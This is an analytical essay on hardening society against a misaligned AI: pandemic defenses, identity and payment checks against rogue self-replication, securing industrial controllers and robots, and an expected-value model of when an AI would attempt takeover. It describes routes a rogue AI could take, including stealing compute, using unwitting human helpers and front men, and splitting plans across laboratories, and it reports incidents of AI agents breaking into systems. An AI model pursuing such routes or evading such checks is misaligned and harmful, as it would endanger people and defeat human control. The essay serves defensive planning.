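Respirators and clean air protect people from an airborne disease even if nobody has identified it. Esvelt wanted a powered respirator that anyone could wear through a working day without training. A battery-driven pump would push filtered air into a mask so that the wearer breathed only that air. He roughly calculated that a person sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and that a good powered respirator would cut this to between one and six. That might not be enough protection in the worst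 rooms, so he suggested adding germ-killing lights inside the device.

Nobody was making a suitable mask in 2022. Esvelt thought that making one needed no scientific breakthrough, and that a stockpile for essential workers would cost less than $300 per person. It may be harder to get workers such as nurses and truck drivers to trust the mask enough to go to work while a deadly disease is spreading.

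Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, which made them safer than other indoor spaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy. Far-UVC lamps are an alternative. Their ultraviolet light destroys microbes in the air and on surfaces, but its wavelength is so short that the outer layer of skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb it.

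How well the lamps work depends on how bright they are allowed to be. Under the exposure limit that an American professional body recommends, Esvelt estimated that far-UVC would eliminate more than 99% of airborne pathogens within five minutes. Under a stricter international limit, the figure was about 80%. Even at the American limit, the light would destroy only about 5% of the pathogens in droplets that travel between two people in under a second as they talk. Brighter light during conversations might solve this, if it proves safe.

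Laboratory studies had shown by 2022 that far-UVC light kills germs, but nobody had yet shown that it reduces the spread of disease among people. To test this, Esvelt proposed installing lamps at many workplaces and switching them on in a randomly chosen half of the workplaces.

He also hoped that employers would pay for the lamps to reduce sick leave. At 2022 prices, running enough lamps for 100 square meters cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, and infectious disease cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. If ten people worked in that space, their illnesses would cost about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of those illnesses to pay for themselves. Far-UVC LEDs could be much cheaper, but their efficiency had to improve at least fiftyfold first.

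### Vaccines and tests come later

Vaccines require more information about the agent. Scientists can design a vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer. The G7 countries and the United States have set a goal of 100 days. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of Americans and as many as half of Europeans in the first 100 days after scientists sequenced it.

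If cases double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, which in theory turns one infection into more than eight billion. If clean air and masks lengthen the doubling time to ten days, one infection becomes about a thousand over the same period, and a vaccine that would have come too late might arrive in time.

| Defense | What people must know about the agent first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
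| Respirators | Nothing, if it is airborne | Workers must have them and trust them |
| Clean air and far-UVC | Nothing, if it is airborne | Most buildings would need new equipment |
| Metagenomic sequencing | Nothing | Somebody has to act on the alarm |
| DNA screening | Which sequences are dangerous | Some suppliers don't take part |
| Rapid tests | What to test for | Infected people have to isolate |
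| Vaccines | Usually its genome | Production and distribution take months |

An AI that designs its own pathogen would presumably make one that existing vaccines and drugs don't stop, so defenses that require no knowledge of the pathogen deserve priority. American planners instead prioritized biomedicine, which accounted for more than two thirds of the money requested in the government's pandemic plan, according to Esvelt.

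### Could a pathogen kill everyone?

The engineered diseases in *AI 2027* spread unnoticed until the AI triggers them, and most people then die within hours. Buterin doubts that such a clean victory is realistic. In *My response to AI 2027*, he estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant notice of infection threefold, and stronger immune defenses by half as much again. These effects multiply:

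4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak dies out when each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. Suppose a disease is about as contagious as measles, with each patient infecting 15 others. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 lowers that number to about 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. Each person infected in the original attack leads to about six cases in total, including their own. This average stays the same however many places the attacker strikes at once, a great advantage over defenses that have to find and contain every outbreak.

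Buterin's figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. He estimates that the defenses together would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. At 10, each patient in this example still infects 1.5 others, and the outbreak grows. Coverage matters even more. If the defenses reach only half the settings where people catch the disease, each patient still infects about eight others. A few well-equipped countries could not protect the rest.

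He accepts that biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous however well people prepared, and his argument doesn't cover every weapon an AI might build. He also thinks even unreliable defenses could be useful. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he and his colleagues kept short and simple. He can imagine something more like a war than a sudden massacre. But he still finds the outlook "pretty grim for humanity" if the first superintelligence is misaligned and both its developer and the US government trust it, because it would have greater skill and a stronger starting position.

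He accepts that people could defeat any particular plan, including a biological one, if a friendly AI of similar ability helped them prepare. He doubts that such an AI would exist, because he expects power to be concentrated in very few companies by then, and he fears that an AI six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought a six-month gap might be tolerable, since physical equipment takes years to install. Abram Demski objected more generally that refuting the methods people have thought of proves little, because a superintelligence would probably find a better one.

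Demski's point is fair, but it applies less to clean air than to most defenses, because defenders don't have to guess which airborne disease an attacker will choose. Buterin is more convincing on the narrow question of pathogens, because even a very lethal disease would be an unreliable way to kill everyone, and good defenses would make it much less reliable. Kokotajlo's argument about takeover is stronger than Buterin's, at least for the trusted AI he describes, because that AI could follow the disease with other attacks. An escaped AI without weapons or robots would find it much harder to attack the survivors.

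### What could survivors still do?

A disease that infected everybody and killed 99% of them would leave about 80 million people alive. That is more than enough to avoid extinction, but an AI could take permanent control without killing them. The survivors would have to feed themselves, communicate and stop the AI, possibly all at once and after most services had failed.

The survivors' fate would depend largely on whether the AI still needed people. If it had no robots to repair power lines and replace broken parts, the epidemic would disrupt its own supplies, and survivors could switch off its data centers or stop maintaining them. If it had automated factories and armed drones, it would need nothing from the survivors and could hunt them down, as the AI in the scenario does.

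Keeping society organized is probably a stronger reason to stockpile respirators than the number of lives they would save directly. Esvelt estimates that the Americans who provide food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing make up just over 10% of the population. If good respirators kept those people safe and at work, much of the rest could stay at home until the danger passed. The AI would then face a country that still had electricity and a police force.

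Some of these preparations could also help the attacker. Esvelt recommends operating essential equipment remotely where possible, so that workers don't infect each other. But an AI that breaks into the controls of a remotely operated water plant could shut off the water during the epidemic. The plant would need manual controls that nobody can override from outside, and protected workers close enough to use them.

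## Can identity and payment checks keep a rogue AI from money and computing power?

A rogue AI preparing a slow attack would have to keep itself running, and computers powerful enough to run a leading AI model are expensive. In 2024 METR, one of the groups that later examined the Hugging Face break-in, described how an AI might do this in a threat model called rogue replication. In this scenario, an escaped AI earns or steals money, rents or seizes computers, copies itself onto them and survives attempts to shut it down. Each copy can then do the same.

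Banks and cloud companies can interrupt this cycle by refusing to serve a customer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that support themselves, points out that such an agent must receive, store and spend money to pay for its computing, and keep reserves for bad periods. The agent also has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult.

### How much interference stops the growth?

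Suppose an AI rents a computer for $15,000 a month and uses it to earn $20,000 a month. It saves $5,000 a month, so after three months it can pay the first month's rent on a computer for a second copy of itself. Checks that take away part of its income would sharply slow this growth.

| Share of income lost to checks | Left each month after rent | Months to fund another copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | 3 |
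| 10% | $3,000 | 5 |
| 20% | $1,000 | 15 |
| 25% | $0 | Never |

If payment checks block more than 25% of the AI's money, it can't pay for the computing power it runs on. The checks can therefore stop its growth even if they let most of the money through, whereas a single missed software flaw may be enough for a break-in.

This works only because the AI's profit margin is thin. If it earned $100,000 a month, the checks would have to take 85% of its income. If it stole $1 million once, it could pay the rent for more than five years without earning anything.

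### What AI agents have managed in tests

RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. In some, the AI has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

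In the AI Security Institute's tests, models were best at getting money and computing power, the steps that identity and payment checks are meant to block. They had more trouble copying themselves onto a new computer and keeping their access to it. The institute's report gives no separate result for the identity checks, and all the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. The institute thinks the models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It has also not yet found evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

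The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems could not yet combine the necessary skills over long periods in the real world. That summer's incidents weaken this conclusion somewhat, since OpenAI's agents kept regaining access to Hugging Face's systems for two and a half days. But those agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had no bills to pay. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still treated the replication results as evidence about separate skills, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

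There is less evidence on whether an AI can make money. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Later that year, researchers working with Anthropic tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In simulation, the agents stole $4.6 million from contracts that real thieves had already robbed. GPT-5 also searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in total, and the search cost $3,476.

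A profit of about $200 would not pay for much replication, but the models in these experiments are now more than a year old. Better models would find more, although smart contract owners can run the same searches first. The most recent evidence is that Claude Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number during its attack on PyPI. It tried only briefly, in the middle of another task, so this shows little about what it could earn with a serious attempt.

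### Identity checks and monitoring at banks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are. The United States and many other countries extend these rules to exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000.

Banks monitor accounts for suspicious payments, but criminal accounts are so rare that most alerts can be false. Suppose a rogue AI controls 100 of a bank's 10 million accounts. If the bank's software flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the legitimate accounts, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would have to investigate more than 100 customers for each AI-controlled account they found. AI could help them sort the alerts, and Carlsmith includes monitoring for rogue AI activity among the jobs he would give to AIs.

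Cryptocurrency gets around some of these checks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. Stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, are an important exception because the company that issues them can usually freeze them. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires issuers to be able to do this when lawfully ordered. Freezing works quickly, but only after somebody has identified the right wallet.

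### Cloud companies and chip sellers

The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar rule for cloud computing, which would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The AI policy database AGORA lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers of advanced AI chips now need a license if they know that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced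 AI Chips* (2026).

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sellers must be able to show how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data center won't provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

The rule is meant to stop companies from using rented computers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It has nothing to do with rogue AI. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 2,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. If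 one copy of an AI needed eight A100s, 300 copies could run without reaching the threshold.

Still, the rule gives data centers a commercial reason to find out who their customers are. Customer records would be most useful after someone discovers a rogue AI. A cloud company that finds one of the AI's accounts could use the records to look for others with the same owner or payment details and shut them all down together, instead of closing one while the rest keep running.

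The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties for the AI industry. It argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and that companies might avoid the field to escape scrutiny. It says governments should first try heavier penalties, stronger enforcement and better security practices.

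Heavier penalties wouldn't deter an AI, though they might deter its human helpers. The Cato Institute's warning about privacy is stronger, because KYC collects personal information from every honest customer to catch a few dishonest ones. Limiting the checks to customers who rent enough computing power to run many copies of a leading model would reduce the loss of privacy. But it would also let small operations avoid the checks, so a threshold meant to contain a rogue AI would have to be far below the one in the chip rule.

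### When the customer is supposed to be an AI

Banks used to treat automated activity on an account as a warning sign, but that is changing because businesses now authorize AI agents to shop for them. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* reports that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have completed thousands of such transactions. An agent doesn't have the identity document or the face that an identity check usually compares.

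A seller dealing with an AI agent needs to know who authorized it, what it may buy and whether the permission is still valid. The technology for checking this has not kept up with interest in agents, according to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026). Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* describes standards still under development and explains that existing identity systems don't work well with agents that inherit someone else's login details.

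Good identity and payment standards could make containment easier than it was before agents existed. If every lawful agent carried proof of a responsible owner and a spending limit, sellers could refuse any agent without that proof. Until then, rogue agents will be harder to notice as lawful agents become more common.

Requiring an AI to prove who owns it would not stop one that its owner trusts to spend money, because its authority is genuine. ITPro gives the example of an agent that keeps renewing software licenses nobody approved, with payments that all look normal. A misaligned AI with access to a company's budget could rent computers in the same way. Spending limits and expiring permissions would restrict it more than any identity check.

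### The record with human criminals

Financial controls have been in place for decades, but criminals still move enormous sums. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. In the earlier example, a loss of 0.2% would cost the AI $40 a month and would not noticeably slow its growth.

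The estimate is old, and it understates what the controls achieve, because criminals also lose money to launderers and some give up or never try. Nobody knows how large these effects are. But the controls would need to work far better against AIs than the seizure figure suggests they work against people.

State hackers show how much a skilled attacker can steal. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the hypothetical rent of $15,000 a month per copy, that would keep more than 8,000 copies of an AI running for a year. Spending the money is harder than stealing it, since anyone can watch the coins move on a public ledger and exchanges can refuse them. North Korea's hackers also have the support of a government, trained staff and people abroad, all of which an escaped AI would lack at first.

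### Front men, honest work and stolen computers

An AI that can't pass an identity check could look for a person who can. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks confirm that a customer exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they make their own decisions. Rules that require companies to name their real owners don't help much either, because an AI can't legally own a company, and the person named might be the true legal owner even if an AI makes the company's decisions.

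A front man is a risk to the AI because he can report it to the police or keep the money, and the AI can't sue him. Each additional front man is another person who might do either. Banks may also notice when someone with a modest job starts paying for large amounts of computing power. Identity checks still have some value because they force the AI to rely on people it doesn't control.

Lawful earnings are harder to stop. If an AI writes software that customers are happy with, the payment records show no crime and nobody has a reason to complain. The checks can then catch only the false identity behind the account, and a bank that misses it will see an ordinary business with regular income.

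An AI that steals computing power doesn't need to rent it, so its finances are largely irrelevant. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 broke into deliberately vulnerable test machines and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the older Opus 4. The copies could then attack other machines.

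The agent running on Opus copied a much smaller model, not itself. Copying Opus would require more powerful hardware and the model's parameters, which Anthropic keeps private. Owners of expensive AI computers would also probably notice someone else using them. But for an open-weight model that fits on a single chip, there may be no payment for a bank to block and no new customer for a cloud company to check, so only better security on the machines themselves would help.

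### Would law-abiding AIs leave less for a rogue one?

Well-behaved AIs may hold a rogue one back by competing with it, which Carlsmith calls "eating free energy". The argument is convincing for lawful earnings. If a task pays $100 when only people can do it, the first AI that can do it for $5 would make a profit of $95. Once many companies offer AIs that do the same work, the price might fall to $6, and the rogue AI would have to do 95 times as much work for the same profit. If the rogue AI is a copy of a commercial model, it also competes with its own developer, which starts with far more money and customers.

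Competitors' head start could also last a long time. An escaped AI that starts with $1 million and doubles its wealth every six months would need about ten years to catch up with a company that starts with $1 billion and doubles its wealth every year.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) studies a related question with an economic model in which small software changes make a few machines behave differently. In the model, market forces would stop these rogue machines from spreading if everyone had perfect information. That condition is important because a rogue AI has a strong reason to hide what it is, and its customers may not care as long as the work is good.

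Competition gives much less protection against theft. The price of honest work doesn't affect an AI that steals from other people's accounts, and a richer economy run by software contains more to steal. An AI running on stolen computers also has almost no costs, so it would keep nearly all of the $6 in the example. To take over, an AI needs only enough money for its plan, which might be very little for some biological attacks. It doesn't need to become richer than everyone else.

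The effect also disappears if the rogue AI is much more capable than competing AIs, since it could then sell things nobody else can make. Carlsmith's doubts about making competition a focus of safety work seem right, if only because companies already have strong commercial reasons to use well-behaved AIs, while few have much reason to check their customers for rogue AIs.

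## Can AI be kept from machines that act on the physical world?

Even an AI with plenty of money and servers needs machines or people to repair a power line, hold territory, make weapons or replace its own worn-out hardware. Many routes to takeover include one of those steps, so keeping AI away from machines should raise the containment ceiling.

Breaking things requires much less access than building them. An attacker can spoil a warehouse of food by changing one temperature setting, but running a chip plant takes capable robots or skilled workers. The "blitz" described earlier relies mostly on breaking things, but an AI can't do without people unless it can build and maintain things.

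### Freezers at 50 degrees

Industrial controllers are small computers that run equipment such as pumps, boilers and freezers. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in France and heated the freezers, some to 50°C. The attack hit about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026). The finance minister said there was no risk to food supplies. Eurasia Review reports that a second wave hit more than 100 locations in at least ten other European countries in early November.

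There is no public evidence that AI agents carried out these attacks, and the attackers hardly needed AI. Kevin Tellier of the French security firm Synacktiv says in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that British officials warned that the French fridges had default passwords and a direct connection to the internet. *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers controllers from one of the affected makers and advises keeping such devices off the internet.

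Stores that followed this advice seem to have done better. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that all 23 affected stores at the Swedish chain ICA had connected their equipment outside the chain's central network. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel said most of its customers had switched to a secure connection after the French attack, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026). Sabcobel then found only about 20 affected units among the hundreds of systems it manages.

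Cybernews' *Refrigerator hacks in Europe* reports that the security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. Many of these systems will never get a patch because their makers no longer support them.

Attacks on other controllers can do more harm. Malware that Palo Alto Networks links to Russian actors cut off the heating in more than 600 Ukrainian apartment buildings for two days in freezing weather. A rogue AI that cut off power and water in many countries at once could cause the chaos a blitz depends on, especially if it also attacked the systems that repair crews use.

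### Safeguards that don't depend on software

At one Swedish supermarket, staff could see that hot air was blowing into the freezers but couldn't change the temperature, according to Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident*. On-site controls are little use if they go through software an attacker has taken over.

In August 2026, the security company Claroty showed that a compromised Danfoss controller could turn off the cooling while reporting false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. A safeguard against a very capable AI should therefore work even if the AI controls every program, including those that display readings and check permissions.

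| Safeguard | Does it survive a full software compromise? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | Yes, if the switch acts directly on the machine | Somebody has to notice the problem and be there |
| Physical disconnection | Yes, while it lasts | No remote monitoring, and updates can carry malware in |
| One-way data link | Yes, against commands from outside | Software inside may already be compromised and send false readings |
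| Limits built into hardware | Yes | They stop only the dangers that designers foresaw |
| Human authorization | Only if approval works a physical switch | The AI may deceive the person who approves |

A one-way data link can be an optical cable with a light source at the machine's end and only a detector at the other. A supermarket chain could use one to monitor its freezers from headquarters, but nobody could send a command back over it because the freezers' end has no detector. Eurasia Review argues that a contractor who monitors equipment remotely shouldn't automatically be able to change how it operates. A one-way link physically prevents remote changes, so a technician has to visit whenever a setting needs changing.

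Hardware limits can be simple. A mechanical switch could cut power to a freezer's defrost heater whenever the temperature rises above 10°C. An attacker could still turn off the cooling, but the food would spoil more slowly, giving staff more time to save it.

Disconnected machines are less convenient. Tellier says technicians have to update some refrigeration systems by plugging a USB stick into each device. This is slow, but it also prevents an attacker from changing thousands of devices at once. It isn't a complete defense, since the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges probably got in on a USB stick.

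### Five million robots, mostly fixed in place

Factories worldwide operated about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor. An AI that took them over could wreck products or injure workers, but it couldn't send the arms anywhere. To make weapons with them, it would usually need someone to change the tools and bring different parts.

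Humanoid robots can move around, but there are far fewer of them. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 for China alone in the same six months (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Manufacturers disagree about whether robots on wheels count as humanoid, which may explain some of the difference.

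Few of these robots do useful physical work. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (El Diario Web, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that a third went into entertainment and only 12.8% into manufacturing. That would be about 2,800 factory robots in half a year.

Robot security is uneven. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a flaw in the wireless setup of several robots made by Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. The robots share built-in credentials, so anyone who knows them and comes within Bluetooth range can take full control. A hijacked robot might then infect others nearby, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). Yet *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave Unitree's G1 model a B+ for security, partly because its researchers couldn't break one layer of the robot's encryption, though that encryption doesn't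 help much if an attacker can get in through the wireless setup.

Remote updates could be a bigger danger than Bluetooth. If a maker can update its robots over the internet, an AI that broke into the maker's servers could send malicious software to all of them at once. Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots. If an AI hijacked all of them, they could hurt people but not hold much territory, because they would be scattered across many places and need charging. Owners could limit the damage with an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, and makers could require someone to press a button on the robot before it accepts an update.

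### Laboratories and weapons

An AI can do biology without a humanoid robot by sending instructions over the internet to a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for customers on automated equipment. In work published in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. The AI chose what to try next, while people prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials.

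A cloud laboratory can check who its customers are, as DNA suppliers do. Checking the experiments is harder than screening DNA orders, because the same steps of mixing and heating liquids may be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. An AI could also split a project among several laboratories so that none of them can tell what the project is for. The people who load the materials are therefore a useful safeguard, if they know what the materials are and can refuse to continue.

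In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections to verify compliance, and it covers only the final decision. A misaligned AI that analyzes satellite data could still falsely report a missile attack, and a human could then order a nuclear response. Human control protects against this only if the person can check the warning against sensors that the AI can't alter.

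The statement also doesn't cover armed drones or other conventional weapons. Armies have a strong reason to let these weapons act without an operator, because an enemy can jam the radio link. For drones, hardware limits, such as a fuse that a person must arm by hand before launch, would be more reliable than software rules.

### Human hands

Even if an AI couldn't control any machines, it could still look for people to do physical work for it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligences could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a similar arrangement with cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks it could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that people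 would put up with it.

People who work for an AI might not realize it. An electrician who installs a company's servers has no reason to suspect that an AI runs the company, and a courier who carries a parcel between two laboratories doesn't usually ask what's inside. An AI could divide its plan into ordinary jobs at ordinary wages, and only someone who saw several of the jobs together would have cause for alarm.

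A misaligned AI takes more risk when its human helpers know what they are helping it do, because any of them might report it. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports it is 18% with ten helpers and 87% with a hundred. The AI would therefore prefer plans that need only a few of these helpers, such as making a pathogen, to plans that need a large workforce. Requiring two people to approve the use of dangerous equipment helps because it adds another person who might report the AI.

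The incentives for companies and governments mostly favor connecting machines to AI. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes a market push to join factory machinery to ordinary computer networks and to give robots AI that can work independently. China's latest five-year plan puts robotics at the center of the country's industry, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Kokotajlo expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence to gain enormous economic and military advantages. If he is right, a country that kept AI out of its factories would fear falling behind one that didn't.

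A general ban on connecting AI to machines therefore looks unrealistic. Hardware limits look more feasible, since a factory can let AI run its equipment and still keep mechanical cutoffs that the AI can't change. Such limits prevent specific accidents and sabotage, but they would not stop an AI from gradually taking over the work that people now do.

### How long will AI need people?

While that work is unfinished, an AI has a reason not to kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy the system that sustains it. Much of what those people know exists only in their heads. The AI might work out how to do their jobs, but it would have to test its whole supply chain before it could rely on the result, and tests on that scale would be hard to hide.

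Cotra proposed a milestone for the end of this protection, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", in which AIs and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine materials, make chips, and build and repair power plants. In January 2026 she thought this could happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

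Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly about robots. Cotra thinks robots mainly need better AI, and expects it to arrive soon. Lee thinks robots' hands are still far worse than human hands and that robots break down too often. The number of robots in use depends heavily on how long they last. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, which is slower than recent growth, they will have built about 51 million by the end of 2035. But if each robot wore out after a week of work, fewer than 500,000 would be working at any one time.

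Lee also sees lost knowledge as an obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on that work because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for chip plants, where demand is high, but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, where few companies would pay to automate a job that one experienced technician does. Lee's long timeline relies on the slow spread of delivery robots and self-driving cars, but AI that can do research might speed up robotics. Cotra also mentions tiny self-replicating machines as a way to do without ordinary robots, in which case the number of humanoids wouldn't matter.

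AI's dependence on human labor protects people's lives better than it protects their control over the future. Cotra points out that AIs could take over while they still need people for physical tasks, and rule those people by force or deception. Workers could strike or sabotage the power supply, but they lose leverage as fewer of them are needed. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track that number as it falls. An AI would struggle to secretly control tens of millions of people, but if it needed only a few thousand, it might be able to pay or threaten enough of them.

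## Does a harder world make a misaligned AI cooperate, wait or strike early?

Most defenses leave an attacker some chance of success, though that chance is trivial for an AI below the containment ceiling. Hardening can still prevent a takeover by an AI above the ceiling if the AI considers its odds and decides that an attempt isn't worth the risk.

### The odds at which an attempt pays

Suppose a misaligned AI assigns the value T to a successful takeover, F to a failed attempt, and C to cooperating, which means continuing to do what people ask. If it maximizes expected value and its chance of success is p, it attempts a takeover only if pT + (1 − p)F is greater than C. Rearranged, the condition is

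p > (C − F) / (T − F)

With T = 100, F = 0 and C = 20, the AI does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 20%. Hardening that cuts this chance from 30% to 10% therefore leads the AI to cooperate instead of attacking, even though an attack could still succeed.

Now suppose the AI expects its developer to replace it next month. It has little to gain from cooperating, so C is 1 and the threshold falls to 1%. After the same hardening, its chance of success is still ten times the threshold, so it attacks.

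Setting F at zero assumes that people notice a failed attempt and delete the AI. If C is 20 and three quarters of failures go unnoticed, with the AI then returning to work, failure is worth 15 on average. The threshold for attacking drops to about 6%, so a 10% chance of success is again enough. Good detection can therefore deter attacks as well as interrupt them.

### What Carlsmith adds to the formula

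Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five factors that determine whether an AI's incentives favor takeover. These factors fit into the formula, and hardening affects most of them.

| Factor | Place in the formula | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the best option other than takeover | C | Little or none |
| Ambition, or how much the AI values the world it would control | Raises T | Lowers T if the AI could win only by wrecking what it wants |
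| Inhibition, or dislike of what it must do to win | Lowers T | Matters more when fewer routes are open |
| Chance of success | p | Lowers p |
| Aversion to failure | F | Lowers F if failed attempts are easier to detect |

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of success, but she would have to lie, steal and live abroad under a false name. Suppose those burdens make the money worth only $6 million to her, her job is worth $2 million to her, and getting caught would be as bad as losing $3 million. She would need about a 56% chance of success for the theft to be worthwhile, so she doesn't steal.

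The classic argument for expecting AI takeover leaves out most of these considerations because it assumes a superintelligence that can take over easily in many ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it dislikes killing, it can find a way to take over without it. Even a slight preference for being in charge is therefore enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check, again and again, that it has done so.

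Carlsmith points out that trying to take over looks much worse to the AI if it carries even a 1% risk that people shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip. If cooperating is worth 99.9 to the AI, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0, the AI does better by attempting takeover only if its chance of success is more than 99.9%. Hardening could deter an AI with such modest goals long before it made takeover impossible.

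Closing routes also makes imperfect training more useful. An AI trained to have a mild dislike of deception might just choose a different route if it had a dozen. If every remaining route required deceiving hundreds of people, the same dislike could be enough to stop the AI.

Carlsmith calls a situation a "vulnerability condition" if AIs would have a dangerous option when people made no active effort to restrict them. The condition is "global" if that option could permanently disempower humanity. People may still hope to block every such option, but once they can't, they depend at least partly on the AIs' motives. This is the situation above the containment ceiling. Carlsmith also separates "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from "non-easy" power-seeking, which has a real chance of failing. Hardening that doesn't raise the ceiling far enough to contain an AI can still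 make an easy takeover risky.

If a takeover requires several AIs, each has to want to take part. Five AIs with different goals might agree to split a prize worth 100 into shares of 20. If each already gets 20 from cooperating with people, none has a reason to join, even if success is certain. Copies of one model may share a goal and so have no need to split the prize, though Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power only for itself.

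### Could a misaligned AI do better within the law?

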